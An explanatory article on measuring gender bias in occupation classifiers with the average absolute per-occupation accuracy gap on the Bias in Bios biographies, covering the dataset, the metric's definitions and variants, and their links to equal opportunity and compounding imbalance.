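# Measuring gender bias in a text classifier by the accuracy gap between men and women in each occupation

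## The task, the biographies and the idea of the measure

Occupation classification is the task of predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, choosing from a fixed list. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use the task to measure gender bias because a classifier can be right more often about men than about women in the same occupation. For example, it might label 80% of male surgeons correctly but only 60% of female surgeons.

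The average absolute gap is the size of the difference between the classifier's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men in each occupation, regardless of which is higher, averaged over all occupations. Papers report it as |Diff| or ExBias, usually in percentage points. A classifier that is equally accurate for men and women in every occupation scores zero.

### Why unequal errors matter in recruiting

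*Bias in Bios* by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) supplied both the usual data for this measure and the usual argument for caring about it, which concerns recruiting. Recruiters look for candidates on the web, where people's current occupations are not always listed in a form that a database can sort, so they often have to read candidates' pages to find out. A classifier could do that reading, but it would make mistakes, and a surgeon it labelled a nurse would not appear when a hospital searched for surgeons. Such mistakes shrink the pool of candidates without changing its make-up if they affect men and women at the same rate, but if they affect women more often, women make up a smaller share of the pool than of the profession.

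De-Arteaga and colleagues used surgeons as an example. Their simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur in a biography, labelled 71% of the male surgeons correctly and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, the classifier would correctly identify about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified. The minority gender's share falls in this way whenever that gender also has the lower accuracy, as it generally did. Across the 28 occupations, women's accuracy minus men's rose with women's share of the occupation, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier they trained.

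They call this compounding an imbalance, and they simulated what happens if it repeats. In each round, the people the classifier had labelled correctly became the next round's candidates, and the minority's share kept falling. The simulation assumes that nobody enters the pool any other way, which is harsher than any real labour market. The team did not examine a recruiting system in use. They inferred the harm from the arithmetic, which is hard to dispute for a single search.

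### Building the dataset

To measure the gaps, the researchers needed many biographies with known occupations and genders. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in English that begin with a name (two capitalised words) followed by "is a" and a job title from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard occupational classification. The title could include a qualifier, such as "registered" before "nurse". They used a small sample of the archive to identify the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. They then collected biographies for those 28 from sixteen crawls dating from 2014 to 2018. Where two biographies shared a first name, a last name and an occupation, and the middle names did not conflict, the researchers kept one. That left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly,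 words and punctuation marks) and a maximum of 194.

The classifier has to predict a person's occupation from their biography, with the opening sentence removed because it states the occupation. In the team's invented example, that sentence identifies Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which describes her degree from Lehigh University and her experience with weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

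The gender labels are binary and come from the pronouns "she" and "he" in the biographies. People usually write such biographies in the third person, even about themselves, so the team assumed that most subjects had chosen their own pronouns. They could not be sure that the subjects had written the texts, and they noted that two categories leave some people out. Errors in the gender or occupation labels affect the score.

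The remaining text still contains first names and pronouns, which directly indicate a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ran every classifier twice, once with these gender indicators and once without them. Their method for removing the indicators, which they call scrubbing, deletes the subject's first name and eleven words: he, she, his, her, hers, him, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. Most later papers that report the average absolute gap use scrubbed biographies.

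The team put 65% of the biographies into a training set, 10% into a validation set for tuning the classifier, and 25% into a test set. They split each occupation separately in those proportions, because some occupations are small and mostly one gender, and the test set needs enough men and women in each.

The occupations are very uneven in size. Professors account for 118,400 biographies, almost 30% of the total, and rappers for 1,406, yet the average absolute gap gives the two equal weight. The occupations are also very uneven in gender. The table gives some of the gender shares from *Choose Your Lenses* by Orgad and Belinkov (2022), alongside counts from *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* by Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019). Prost and colleagues swapped the "female" and "male" headings, so their printed table shows nine in ten nurses as men. The table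 here corrects this.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,696 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 91% |
| Paralegal | 1,503 | 268 | 85% |
| Teacher | 9,813 | 6,460 | 60% |
| Physician | 20,298 | 20,805 | 49% |
| Professor | 53,438 | 65,049 | 45% |
| Attorney | 12,531 | 20,182 | 38% |
| Software engineer | 1,096 | 5,837 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 15% |
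| Rapper | 136 | 1,274 | 10% |

Only six of the 28 occupations have between 45% and 55% women. Women make up more than four-fifths of the people in six others and less than a quarter in eight. Some groups are therefore small. A test set with a quarter of the biographies has only about 34 female rappers, so one more correct prediction raises a classifier's accuracy on them by three percentage points.

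These are shares of people with biographies on the web, who, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, differ from the workforce. They thought the difference unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems reasonable for comparing accuracy within an occupation, but the table can't serve as labour statistics.

Copies of the dataset also differ. The team released code for rebuilding it from the archive, but people who ran the code later did not always recover every biography. LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a public copy, lacks only 5,557 of the originals. *MABEL* (2022), a paper on reducing gender bias in language models, reports a scrape that recovered 206,511, just over half. Prost and colleagues split their biographies 70/15/15, which gives a smaller test set than the original split. Two papers that name Bias in Bios as their dataset may therefore have tested their classifiers on different people.

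Other teams have built similar datasets in other languages. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, collected 82,863 biographies in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German from the same years of Common Crawl. Men outnumber women by about 1.2 to 1 in the English data and by between 2.5 and 3.5 to 1 in these three languages. Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, found no suitable biographies in Hindi, Bengali or Telugu in the archive, so they translated the English ones with Google Translate.

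### Bias inside a model and bias in what it does

The average absolute gap is an extrinsic metric, meaning it measures bias in a model's performance on a task. An intrinsic metric measures bias in the model's internal representations, without using a task. Intrinsic metrics were first applied to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Each word has its own list, and words with similar uses have similar lists. The best-known intrinsic metric, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), checks whether male words lie closer than female words to, for instance, words about careers. Zhao and colleagues used both kinds of metric. Their intrinsic metric, inBias, takes pairs such as the Spanish "doctor" and "doctora" and compares the masculine form's distance from words like "he" with the feminine form's distance from words like "she".

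We can identify who is harmed much more easily when an extrinsic metric is high than when an intrinsic one is. Orgad and Belinkov imagine a system that filters CVs and picks out qualified men more often than qualified women, so that qualified women lose the chance of a job. If female names lie closer than male names to words about family, that may be a reason for concern, but the measurement doesn't show who is worse off, or how.

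Intrinsic metrics could still be useful if they predicted the extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection. They both decreased and increased the bias in word embeddings, and after each change measured WEAT and the performance gap on the task. The two measures rose and fell together fairly closely in a handful of set-ups, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one.

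Part of that failure arose because WEAT's word lists had little to do with the words in the tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with lists drawn from the task data. The correlations rose to moderate or high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even a well-matched intrinsic metric can therefore track bias in some tasks and not in others, and one has to measure bias in the task itself to know which.

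Evidence from the biographies supports the same conclusion. Orgad and Belinkov compared classifiers that had been debiased in different ways. Their intrinsic metric was the amount of gender information extractable from a classifier's representations, and one of their extrinsic metrics was the sum of the per-occupation gaps, which is closely related to the average absolute gap. The intrinsic metric accounted for 45% of the variation in that sum when computed on the biographies, but 0.2% when computed on sentences from WinoBias, a test set for coreference. Because of results like these, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of bias metrics for language models, recommends that researchers avoid metrics based on embeddings and test fairness on the tasks people use the models for.

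Large language models have since blurred the line between intrinsic and extrinsic tests, because predicting the next word both defines such a model and is a task it performs. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, show that the same test can count as intrinsic in one paper and extrinsic in another. They class Bias in Bios as clearly extrinsic, but warn that an extrinsic test need not be realistic. Across seven language models, they compared three contrived tests of gender and occupation with three more natural uses, such as writing bedtime stories. Choosing the least biased model by the contrived tests identified the least biased model for the natural uses no more often than chance. Occupation classification is more realistic than those contrived tests, since its texts are real and recruiters do have to work out what people do. It is still quite different from making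 a hiring decision, and Lum and colleagues found that results on even the natural uses mostly failed to predict one another.

### Where the measure came from

De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted the gap for each occupation against the share of women in it, rather than reducing their results to a single score. This keeps all the detail but makes it awkward to rank two classifiers. A few months later, several of the same people needed such a ranking to judge a method for reducing bias. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) squared the per-occupation gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that large gaps would count for more.

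The plain average of the absolute gaps appeared in the August 2019 workshop paper by Prost and colleagues. It is often credited to Zhao and colleagues, who used the same quantity in 2020, labelled it |Diff|, and traced their approach to earlier work on coreference. Bansal and colleagues took the definition from them in 2021 and named it ExBias, for extrinsic bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used an average difference in true positive rates, abbreviated TPRD, and cited De-Arteaga and colleagues for it. The true positive rate is the same as accuracy within an occupation, so anyone searching for results has to look under all of these labels.

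The published scores are surprisingly similar. On English biographies without gender indicators, and before any further debiasing, Prost and colleagues measured 7.0 points, Zhao and colleagues 7.26 and Bansal and colleagues 7.47. The 2022 paper on distilled models reported 6.6. A score near seven is typical of ordinary English classifiers of that period. These classifiers differ in architecture and initial word representations, and Bansal and colleagues kept only occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women.

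## How the gap is defined and computed

For a test on K occupations, the average absolute gap is

|Diff| = (1/K) Σ_y |Acc(women, y) − Acc(men, y)|

where y is an occupation and Acc(women, y) is the share of the women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. Σ_y adds up the results for all the occupations, and the vertical bars turn a negative difference into a positive one. With accuracies in per cent, the score is in percentage points. It would reach 100 only if, in every occupation, the classifier were right about everyone of one gender and wrong about everyone of the other.

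To compute it:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the biographies, with their occupations as the right answers. This step doesn't need the gender labels.
2. Run the classifier on held-out biographies, which it has not seen, and record one predicted occupation for each. Most classifiers give every occupation a score, and the highest score is the prediction.
3. Sort the held-out people into cells by true occupation and gender. With 28 occupations there are 56 cells.
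4. In each cell, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of people.
5. In each occupation, subtract the men's accuracy from the women's. This is the per-occupation gap.
6. Drop the minus signs and average the gaps.

Steps 3 to 6 use only each person's true occupation, gender and predicted occupation. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such measures "oblivious" because they don't depend on what information the classifier used or how it used it. An outsider with labelled biographies could therefore compute the score for a company's classifier without access to its inner workings.

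### The published definitions

Zhao and colleagues give no formula. They describe the measure as "the average performance gap across each occupation in the male and female groups", aggregated over the occupations. They specify only in a table caption that the gap is absolute and that performance means accuracy. The scores are too small for the aggregate to be a sum. The simplest classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues had a gap of 16.5 points for surgeons alone, more than twice the 7.26 that Zhao and colleagues report for all 28 English occupations.

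Bansal and colleagues first describe extrinsic bias as the gap in performance before and after debiasing, which is a different quantity. They then adopt Zhao and colleagues' wording as their definition. They define ExBias more clearly in their results section, as the "absolute difference of accuracy between male and female bios, averaged across all occupations".

Neither paper gives the weights, a minimum number of people per cell, or a rule for an occupation with no women or no men in the test set. The number of occupations, K, is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues collected biographies for 72 occupations in Spanish and 27 each in German and French, but their chart of the data covers only the 41, 14 and 20 occupations with at least 200 biographies, and they don't specify which set they averaged over. Bansal and colleagues kept only some of the 28 occupations and don't say how many. Their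 K was probably 17, because the four monolingual figures they report for the share of occupations in which the gap shrank after debiasing (0.411, 0.647, 0.764 and 0.353) match 7, 11, 13 and 6 out of 17.

The name "Diff" goes back to *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced WinoBias. Diff there is a system's F1 score on sentences where the pronoun's gender fits the stereotype for the occupation, minus its F1 score on sentences where it doesn't. F1 penalises both missed links and false ones. On the harder type of sentence, one neural system scored 76.0 when the pronoun fit the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't, so its Diff was 26.6.

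Averaging over occupations is less necessary in the tests that use stereotyped sentences, and it was not done there. A system that expects carpenters to be men and nurses to be women does better on the stereotyped sentences for both occupations, so the two biases add up. The biographies are used to compare women with men, so the same two biases have opposite signs and can offset each other.

### Why the occupations have to stay separate

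Suppose a test set contains 640 people in three occupations, and a classifier gets these results:

| Occupation | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 180 of 200 | 14 of 20 | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| Surgeon | 14 of 20 | 180 of 200 | 70% | 90% | −20 |
| Teacher | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 80% | 78% | +2 |
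| All three pooled | 274 of 320 | 272 of 320 | 85.6% | 85.0% | +0.6 |

The average absolute gap is (20 + 20 + 2) / 3 = 14.0 points. The overall gap is 0.6 points, so anyone who saw only that figure would think the classifier treated men and women almost equally.

Pooling the occupations hides the gaps here because most people of each gender work in the occupation where the classifier does well on that gender. A gender's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the separate occupations, weighted by how many of its members work in each. There are ten times as many female nurses as female surgeons, so the women's 90% accuracy among nurses counts ten times as much as their 70% among surgeons. The reverse is true for men. Both averages come out near 85%, and the 20 female surgeons and 20 male nurses barely affect them.

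The numbers are invented, but they follow the correlation that De-Arteaga and colleagues found between the gaps and women's share of each occupation. We should therefore expect pooling to hide much of the gap in practice, as it did in some results Zhao and colleagues published in 2020. One of their Spanish classifiers correctly classified 61.42% of the women and 61.49% of the men, an overall gap of 0.07 points, but its average absolute gap was 7.13 points. A French classifier built on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, had an overall gap of 0.55 points and an average absolute gap of 8.75. These differences are large, although sampling error accounts for part of any such average.

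Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel when each occupation has equal weight. In the example, the women's three accuracies average 80.0% and the men's 79.3%, a difference of 0.7 points, because the gaps for nurses and surgeons cancel. Averaging the absolute values of the gaps prevents this but loses their direction.

Pooling can also produce a gap when there is none in any occupation. With the same nurses and surgeons but no teachers, a classifier that is right about 90% of nurses and 70% of surgeons, whatever their gender, has an overall accuracy of 88.2% on women and 71.8% on men. The average absolute gap is zero, and the overall gap of 16.4 points arises only because nurses are easier to recognise and most of the women are nurses.

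In their catalogue of metrics, Orgad and Belinkov call the difference between men and women within one class "Gap (Label)" and the difference across the whole dataset "Gap (Gender)". The phrase "the accuracy gap between men and women" could describe either, so a reader has to check which one a paper has computed.

### The link to equal opportunity

De-Arteaga and colleagues write the true positive rate, their name for accuracy within an occupation, as a probability:

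TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Y is the person's true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation and G is the person's gender. The vertical line means "given that", so the expression is the probability that the classifier predicts y for someone of gender g whose occupation is y. The fraction in step 4 estimates this probability, called the true positive rate, so the average absolute gap is an average of absolute differences in true positive rates.

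The gap is related to equal opportunity, a well-known definition of fairness that Hardt and colleagues give for yes-or-no predictors. Equal opportunity requires that, among people for whom "yes" is correct, the predictor answers "yes" at the same rate in both groups. In their lending example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

An occupation classifier chooses among many answers, but one can split its task into a yes-or-no question for each occupation. For the question "Is this person a surgeon?", "yes" is correct for all surgeons, so equal opportunity requires the same accuracy on female surgeons as on male ones. The average absolute gap is zero exactly when this holds in every occupation, and otherwise it is the average distance from equal accuracy. Hardt and colleagues had in mind an outcome that everybody wants, such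 as a loan or a promotion, whereas the label "surgeon" offers this kind of benefit only to surgeons, because it lets recruiters find them under their real occupation.

The gap compares men and women within the same occupation because a perfectly accurate classifier always passes this test, known as equal opportunity. The obvious alternative, demographic parity, requires the classifier to give each label to the same share of women as of men. Hardt and colleagues object that a perfectly accurate predictor can fail that requirement. It would fail on the biographies, because men are far more likely than women to be surgeons.

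Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, equalized odds, which they state for any number of classes. Among people with the same true occupation, the classifier must make each prediction, right or wrong, at the same rate for men and women. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30% of female surgeons as nurses and 30% of male surgeons as physicians, and labels the rest correctly. The gap for surgeons is zero, but the classifier violates equalized odds.

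The measure also departs from the recruiting argument behind it, because it uses the difference between the two accuracies, while De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that women's share of the correctly labelled people depends on the ratio. Among the surgeons a classifier finds, the number of women per man equals the number among all surgeons multiplied by the women's accuracy divided by the men's. If the accuracies are 70% for women and 90% for men, the number of women per man falls by 22%. If they are 10% and 30%, it falls by 67%, although the gap is 20 points in both cases. Orgad and Belinkov mention that a gap can be computed as a quotient, but the average absolute gap uses differences. The same score can therefore mean a much greater loss when accuracy is low, so it is worth publishing the accuracies alongside it.

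### Accuracy that counts people outside the occupation

"Accuracy for surgeons" can also mean the share of all people whom the classifier correctly identifies as a surgeon or not a surgeon. This version counts every nurse and teacher whom the classifier does not label a surgeon as a correct prediction, and it can badly distort the gap.

If the classifier in the table above never mistakes a nurse or a teacher for a surgeon, it answers the question correctly for 314 of the 320 women (14 surgeons and all 300 others), or 98.1%. It is correct for 300 of the 320 men (180 surgeons and all 120 others), or 93.8%. Accuracy is therefore 4.4 points higher for women, although the classifier misses 30% of the female surgeons and only 10% of the male ones.

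The distortion grows with the number of occupations. Every wrong prediction produces two wrong yes-or-no answers, one for the occupation the classifier missed and one for the occupation it chose instead. If the classifier mislabels a share e of the people, the average error rate over K yes-or-no questions is 2e/K. With 28 occupations, a classifier that is wrong about one person in five is 98.6% accurate by this count.

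This probably explains some puzzling figures in *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether reducing bias in a language model makes classifiers built on it fairer. One classifier was based on the language model BERT-large, without debiasing it first, and trained on scrubbed biographies. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.984 on women and 0.982 on men, a difference of only 0.002, but a true positive rate difference of 0.125.

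Tokpo and colleagues don't explain how they counted accuracy, but yes-or-no counting would fit their figures. With their 14 occupations (K = 14), the figures correspond to ordinary accuracies of about 89% on women and 87% on men. These are more believable than 98%, given that Zhao and colleagues reached 84% on English biographies with multilingual BERT. An ordinary accuracy of 98% is possible in principle alongside such a difference, because the minority gender in each occupation has little weight in a pooled figure, but the classifier would have to be almost perfect on everyone else.

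The 12.5-point figure also depends on the choice of occupations. Tokpo and colleagues used the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men, but didn't list them. Based on Orgad and Belinkov's gender shares, the first seven would be dietitian, nurse, paralegal, yoga teacher, model, interior designer and psychologist. The other seven would be rapper, DJ, surgeon, software engineer, composer, comedian and architect. All but psychologist are more than three-quarters one gender, and gaps tend to be largest in such occupations. Tokpo and colleagues also don't say how they combined the 14 gaps into one number. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that their classifier was more biased than those that scored about seven points on all 28 occupations.

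The same arithmetic shows that Zhao and colleagues did not make this mistake in their main English result. Their classifier mislabelled about 15% of one gender and 19% of the other. With those error rates and 28 occupations, the average absolute gap in yes-or-no accuracy could be at most 2.5 points, but they reported a gap of 7.26 points.

### Choices that change the score

The formula above weights all occupations equally, which is the natural reading of "averaged across all occupations". With 28 occupations, a 28-point gap among rappers adds one point to the score, but it would add only a tenth of a point if occupations were weighted by size. Equal weights suit the recruiting argument because searches for surgeons and for rappers are separate, and each can go wrong on its own. Weighting by size better describes the gap in a typical person's occupation. In the three-occupation example, the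 choice hardly matters (14.0 points against 14.4) because the occupations are similar in size.

Some researchers sum the gaps without dividing by the number of occupations, K. Orgad and Belinkov report a sum of 2.35 for a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, with accuracies expressed as fractions. Their printed formula has no absolute-value bars, but they describe the sum as a measure of absolute bias. If the gaps are absolute, dividing the sum by the 28 occupations gives an average gap of 8.4 percentage points.

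Accuracy also depends on how many occupations the model can choose from. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of language models trained on synthetic text, the model chooses between two occupations for each biography. Random guessing would be right half the time, compared with one time in 28 in the usual task. The study still measures differences in true positive rates for the 28 occupations, but it averages their squares. Its scores are on a different scale from |Diff| because of both the two-way choice and the squaring.

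Accuracy is undefined for an empty cell, because step 4 would divide zero by zero. The sensible course is to leave that occupation out, reduce K by one and report the omission. Some code may instead set the accuracy to zero. If a test set had no female rappers and the classifier were right about 84% of the male ones, that zero would create an 84-point gap and add three points to a score averaged over 28 occupations.

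A more common problem is that some occupations have very few women or men in the test set. The percentages Zhao and colleagues report for their German classifiers are consistent with a test set of only 152 women and 386 men. If they averaged over the 14 German occupations in their chart, there were about eleven women per occupation, and one more correct prediction would typically raise an occupation's accuracy on women by nine points. If they used all 27 occupations, there were fewer than six women per occupation on average.

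A minimum cell size would exclude such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues set one for a different purpose. When they trained a classifier to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, they included only occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, which by their count left 21 of the 28. A minimum reduces noise in the average absolute gap, but it also tends to lower the average even if the classifier stays the same. The smallest cells are mostly in occupations dominated by one gender, such as rapper, paralegal and dietitian, where large gaps are most likely. Reports of the score should therefore name the excluded occupations, and comparisons of two classifiers should exclude the same ones for both.

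## Other ways to combine the gaps, and the direction that is lost

Averaging the absolute gaps is one of several ways to combine the occupations' gaps into a single score. Researchers also add the gaps up, square them before averaging, report the largest, or calculate how closely they follow women's share of each occupation. The choice of method can change which of two classifiers looks less biased.

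Suppose we test two classifiers on four occupations. Classifier A has a gap of 5 points in every occupation. Classifier B has no gap in three of them and a gap of 20 points in the fourth.

| Summary of the absolute gaps | A: 5, 5, 5, 5 | B: 0, 0, 0, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Mean square | 25 | 100 |
| Root mean square | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum | 5 | 20 |

A and B tie on the sum and the average, but B looks worse on the other three.

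### Sums, squares and the largest gap

The sum is the average multiplied by the number of occupations, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the average does if they are tested on the same occupations. Its weakness is that it grows with the number of occupations. If accuracies are expressed as fractions, a sum of 2.0 means an average gap of 7.1 percentage points over 28 occupations but 14.3 over 14.

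The root-mean-square gap, which Romanov and colleagues used to give large gaps more weight, is

RMS = √[(1/K) Σ_y gap_y²]

where gap_y is the gap in occupation y. A 20-point gap adds four times as much to the average as a 5-point gap does, but sixteen times as much to the mean square.

The square of the RMS gap equals the square of the average absolute gap plus the variance of the absolute gaps. For classifier B, that is 100 = 25 + 75. The RMS gap is therefore never smaller than the average, and it equals the average only when all the gaps are the same size. A debiasing method can lower the average and still raise the RMS gap if it makes the gaps more uneven. For example, replacing A's four 5-point gaps with 0, 0, 0 and 18 would lower the average from 5 to 4.5 but raise the RMS gap from 5 to 9.

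So we also can't compare an RMS gap in one paper with an average absolute gap in another. *MABEL* reports an RMS gap of 14.4 points for an ordinary BERT classifier. Other papers found average absolute gaps of about seven points for English, but that difference alone is not evidence that the BERT classifier was more biased.

Some papers, including *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, leave out the square root and report the mean square. The mean square ranks any two sets of gaps in the same order as the RMS gap, but its units are harder to read. For example, an RMS gap of 10 points, or 0.10 as a fraction, gives a mean square of 0.01, which looks negligible.

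The recruiting argument supports the plain average rather than squaring. For a given accuracy on men, the number of women per man among the surgeons a classifier finds falls in proportion to the gap. If the classifier is right about 80% of the men, a 5-point gap cuts that number by 6.25% and a 20-point gap cuts it by 25%, four times as much. Squaring requires the further judgement that a severe gap in one occupation is worse than mild gaps in four. Many people would accept that, since B concentrates all the harm on one group while A spreads it thinly. A practical drawback is that squaring also gives most weight to the occupations with the largest measured gaps, which are often the ones with very few women or very few men in the test set.

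The maximum takes the same idea to its limit by counting only the occupation with the largest gap. Romanov and colleagues reported it alongside the RMS gap for worst-case analysis, and it is the natural choice for anyone who must promise that no occupation's gap exceeds some limit. But a classifier with a 20-point gap in only one occupation gets the same score as a classifier with a 20-point gap in all 28.

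Reporting both the RMS and the maximum gap can show whether a method reduced the gaps evenly. Romanov and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for letting predictions depend on people's names, and tested them on census-style data with only two classes, high and low earners. Their most effective penalty cut the RMS gender gap from 29.9 points to 16.3, but the maximum only from 30.3 to 20.1. Since there are only two classes, we can estimate the smaller gap from these figures. Both gaps started at about 30 points and ended near 20 and 11, so the penalty reduced the gap much more in one class than in the other.

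### A reversal on Llama 3.1

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, compared ways of reducing bias in large language models, which they asked to name a person's occupation from a biography. One method, DDP, rewrites the prompt using a causal model of how training data ties social groups to decisions. On two of Meta's models, DDP reduced bias by one measure and increased it by another. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it lowered a figure they call Gap-TPR from 6.05 to 5.72 points but raised the RMS gap from 28.50 to 30.41. On the smaller Llama 3.2, Gap-TPR fell from 4.50 to 1.20 and the RMS gap rose from 25.61 to 29.08, but DDP also cut accuracy from 71.5% to 54.9%.

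It isn't clear what Gap-TPR is. Lin and colleagues describe it as the difference in true positive rate between men and women and say they took their metrics from *MABEL*, where it is the overall gap. In *MABEL*, the BERT classifier classified 84.69% of men and 83.50% of women correctly, and the reported gap is 1.189. The Llama figures don't fit this definition. The accuracies that Lin and colleagues give for men and women differ by 7.23 points without DDP and 6.17 with it. This overall gap also fell with DDP, so the reversal holds whichever figure we use.

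If the RMS gaps are right, Gap-TPR can't be the average absolute gap either. No gap exceeds 100 points, so the square of a gap is at most 100 times the gap, and the average absolute gap is at least the mean square divided by 100. That puts the average at 8.1 points or more without DDP and 9.2 or more with it, while Gap-TPR is 6.05 and 5.72. The average also can't exceed the RMS gap, but these limits are too wide to show whether DDP raised or lowered it, and the paper doesn't report it.

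The rise in the RMS gap may also come from changed predictions for very few people. Lin and colleagues used a reduced copy of the data, Laboratoire Hubert Curien's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*, whose test split has about 2,000 biographies. If that split has the same make-up as the full dataset, it contains about seven rappers, perhaps one of them a woman, and one or two male dietitians. In a group of one or two people, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 50 or 100 points. The RMS gap would rise from 28.50 to 30.41, as it did, if a single gap grew from zero to 56 points and the other 27 stayed the same, so one or two people could account for the whole increase.

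However, the paper doesn't say which split it used for scoring, and another of its results is hard to reconcile with such small cells. Its own method, BBA, reduced the RMS gap on Llama 3.1 to 6.53 points, so no occupation can have a gap above about 35 points. That would take some luck if several cells held only one or two people. The evaluation may have used more biographies than the test split contains. Until that is known, the Llama figures are good evidence that two summaries can disagree, but only weak evidence that DDP made large gaps worse.

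The overall gap and the RMS gap also rank two other debiasing methods in *MABEL* differently, though the disagreement is milder. FairFil had a smaller overall gap than Context-Debias (0.75 points against 0.93) but a larger RMS gap (14.2 against 13.7). Such disagreements are unsurprising because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall gap.

### When a gap makes an imbalance worse

All the summaries in the table above would stay the same if the classifier's advantage in every occupation switched to the other gender, but that switch matters a great deal to a recruiter. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore kept the signs of the gaps. They also proved that if a gender makes up less than half of an occupation and the classifier is less accurate on that gender, then that gender's share of the correctly labelled people is smaller than its share of the occupation.

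To prove it for women, let π be their share of the occupation, and let a_w and a_m be the classifier's accuracy on women and men. Out of everyone in the occupation, a fraction πa_w are women with a correct label, and (1 − π)a_m are men with a correct label. By Bayes' theorem, women's share of the correctly labelled people is

s = πa_w / [πa_w + (1 − π)a_m]

The denominator is the classifier's accuracy on the whole occupation, which is a weighted average of a_w and a_m. If a_w is less than a_m, this average is greater than a_w. Since s is π multiplied by a_w and divided by this average, s is less than π. The same steps prove the theorem for men.

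With the surgeon figures given earlier, this is

s = (0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.0796 / 0.6859 = 0.116

If the surgeons the classifier correctly identifies became the next pool of candidates and the accuracies stayed the same, women's share would fall from 11.6% to 9.2% in the second round and 4.4% by the fifth. In the simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, women's share falls faster because the gap itself changes as the share falls. They fitted a straight line relating one classifier's gaps to each gender's share of the occupation, and used it to predict a new gap in every round.

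The proof never uses the condition that women are in the minority. Whichever gender has the lower accuracy loses share, whether it started with 15% of the occupation or 85%. The condition only determines whether the loss widens the imbalance or, at least at first, narrows it. Two classifiers can therefore have identical absolute gaps and opposite effects:

| Classifier | Occupation | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Women's share of the occupation | Women's share of those labelled correctly |
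|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Nurse | 90% | 70% | 91% | 92.9% |
| C | Surgeon | 70% | 90% | 15% | 12.1% |
| D | Nurse | 70% | 90% | 91% | 88.7% |
| D | Surgeon | 90% | 70% | 15% | 18.5% |

The accuracies are invented, but the shares of women in the two occupations come from Bias in Bios. The average absolute gap, RMS gap and maximum gap are all 20 points for both C and D. C makes nursing more female and surgery more male, while D does the opposite.

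Whether D is the better classifier depends on why we object to gaps. Under equal opportunity, C and D are equally unfair. D misses 30% of the female nurses but only 10% of the male ones, and a woman it misses is not helped by most nurses being women. The best argument for dropping the sign is that each person should have the same chance of a correct label, whatever the gender balance of their occupation.

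De-Arteaga and colleagues give a reason to keep the direction of the gap. They use the idea of compounding injustice from political philosophy, which holds that we have a duty not to harm people through actions that are informed by earlier injustices against them and make those injustices worse. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, a classifier that fails to recognize female surgeons adds to that wrong, while one that fails to recognize male surgeons does not. The argument depends on the history of each occupation, which can't be inferred from the accuracies.

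### Correlation with the share of women

De-Arteaga and colleagues expressed the direction in one number by calculating Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, between the signed gap (women's accuracy minus men's) and women's share of each occupation. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and a high positive value means that the classifier tends to do better on women, relative to men, in occupations with a larger share of women. The correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 mentioned earlier fell to between 0.71 and 0.74 when they removed names and pronouns, so classifiers of this kind resemble C much more than D.

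The correlation ignores the size of the gaps, which is a serious limitation. Halving every gap leaves r unchanged, so a classifier with gaps of half a point could have the same correlation as one with gaps of 20 points. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) therefore reports both the correlation and the sum of the absolute gaps, using the sum to measure how differently a model behaves towards men and women, and the correlation to measure how that behaviour relates to social biases.

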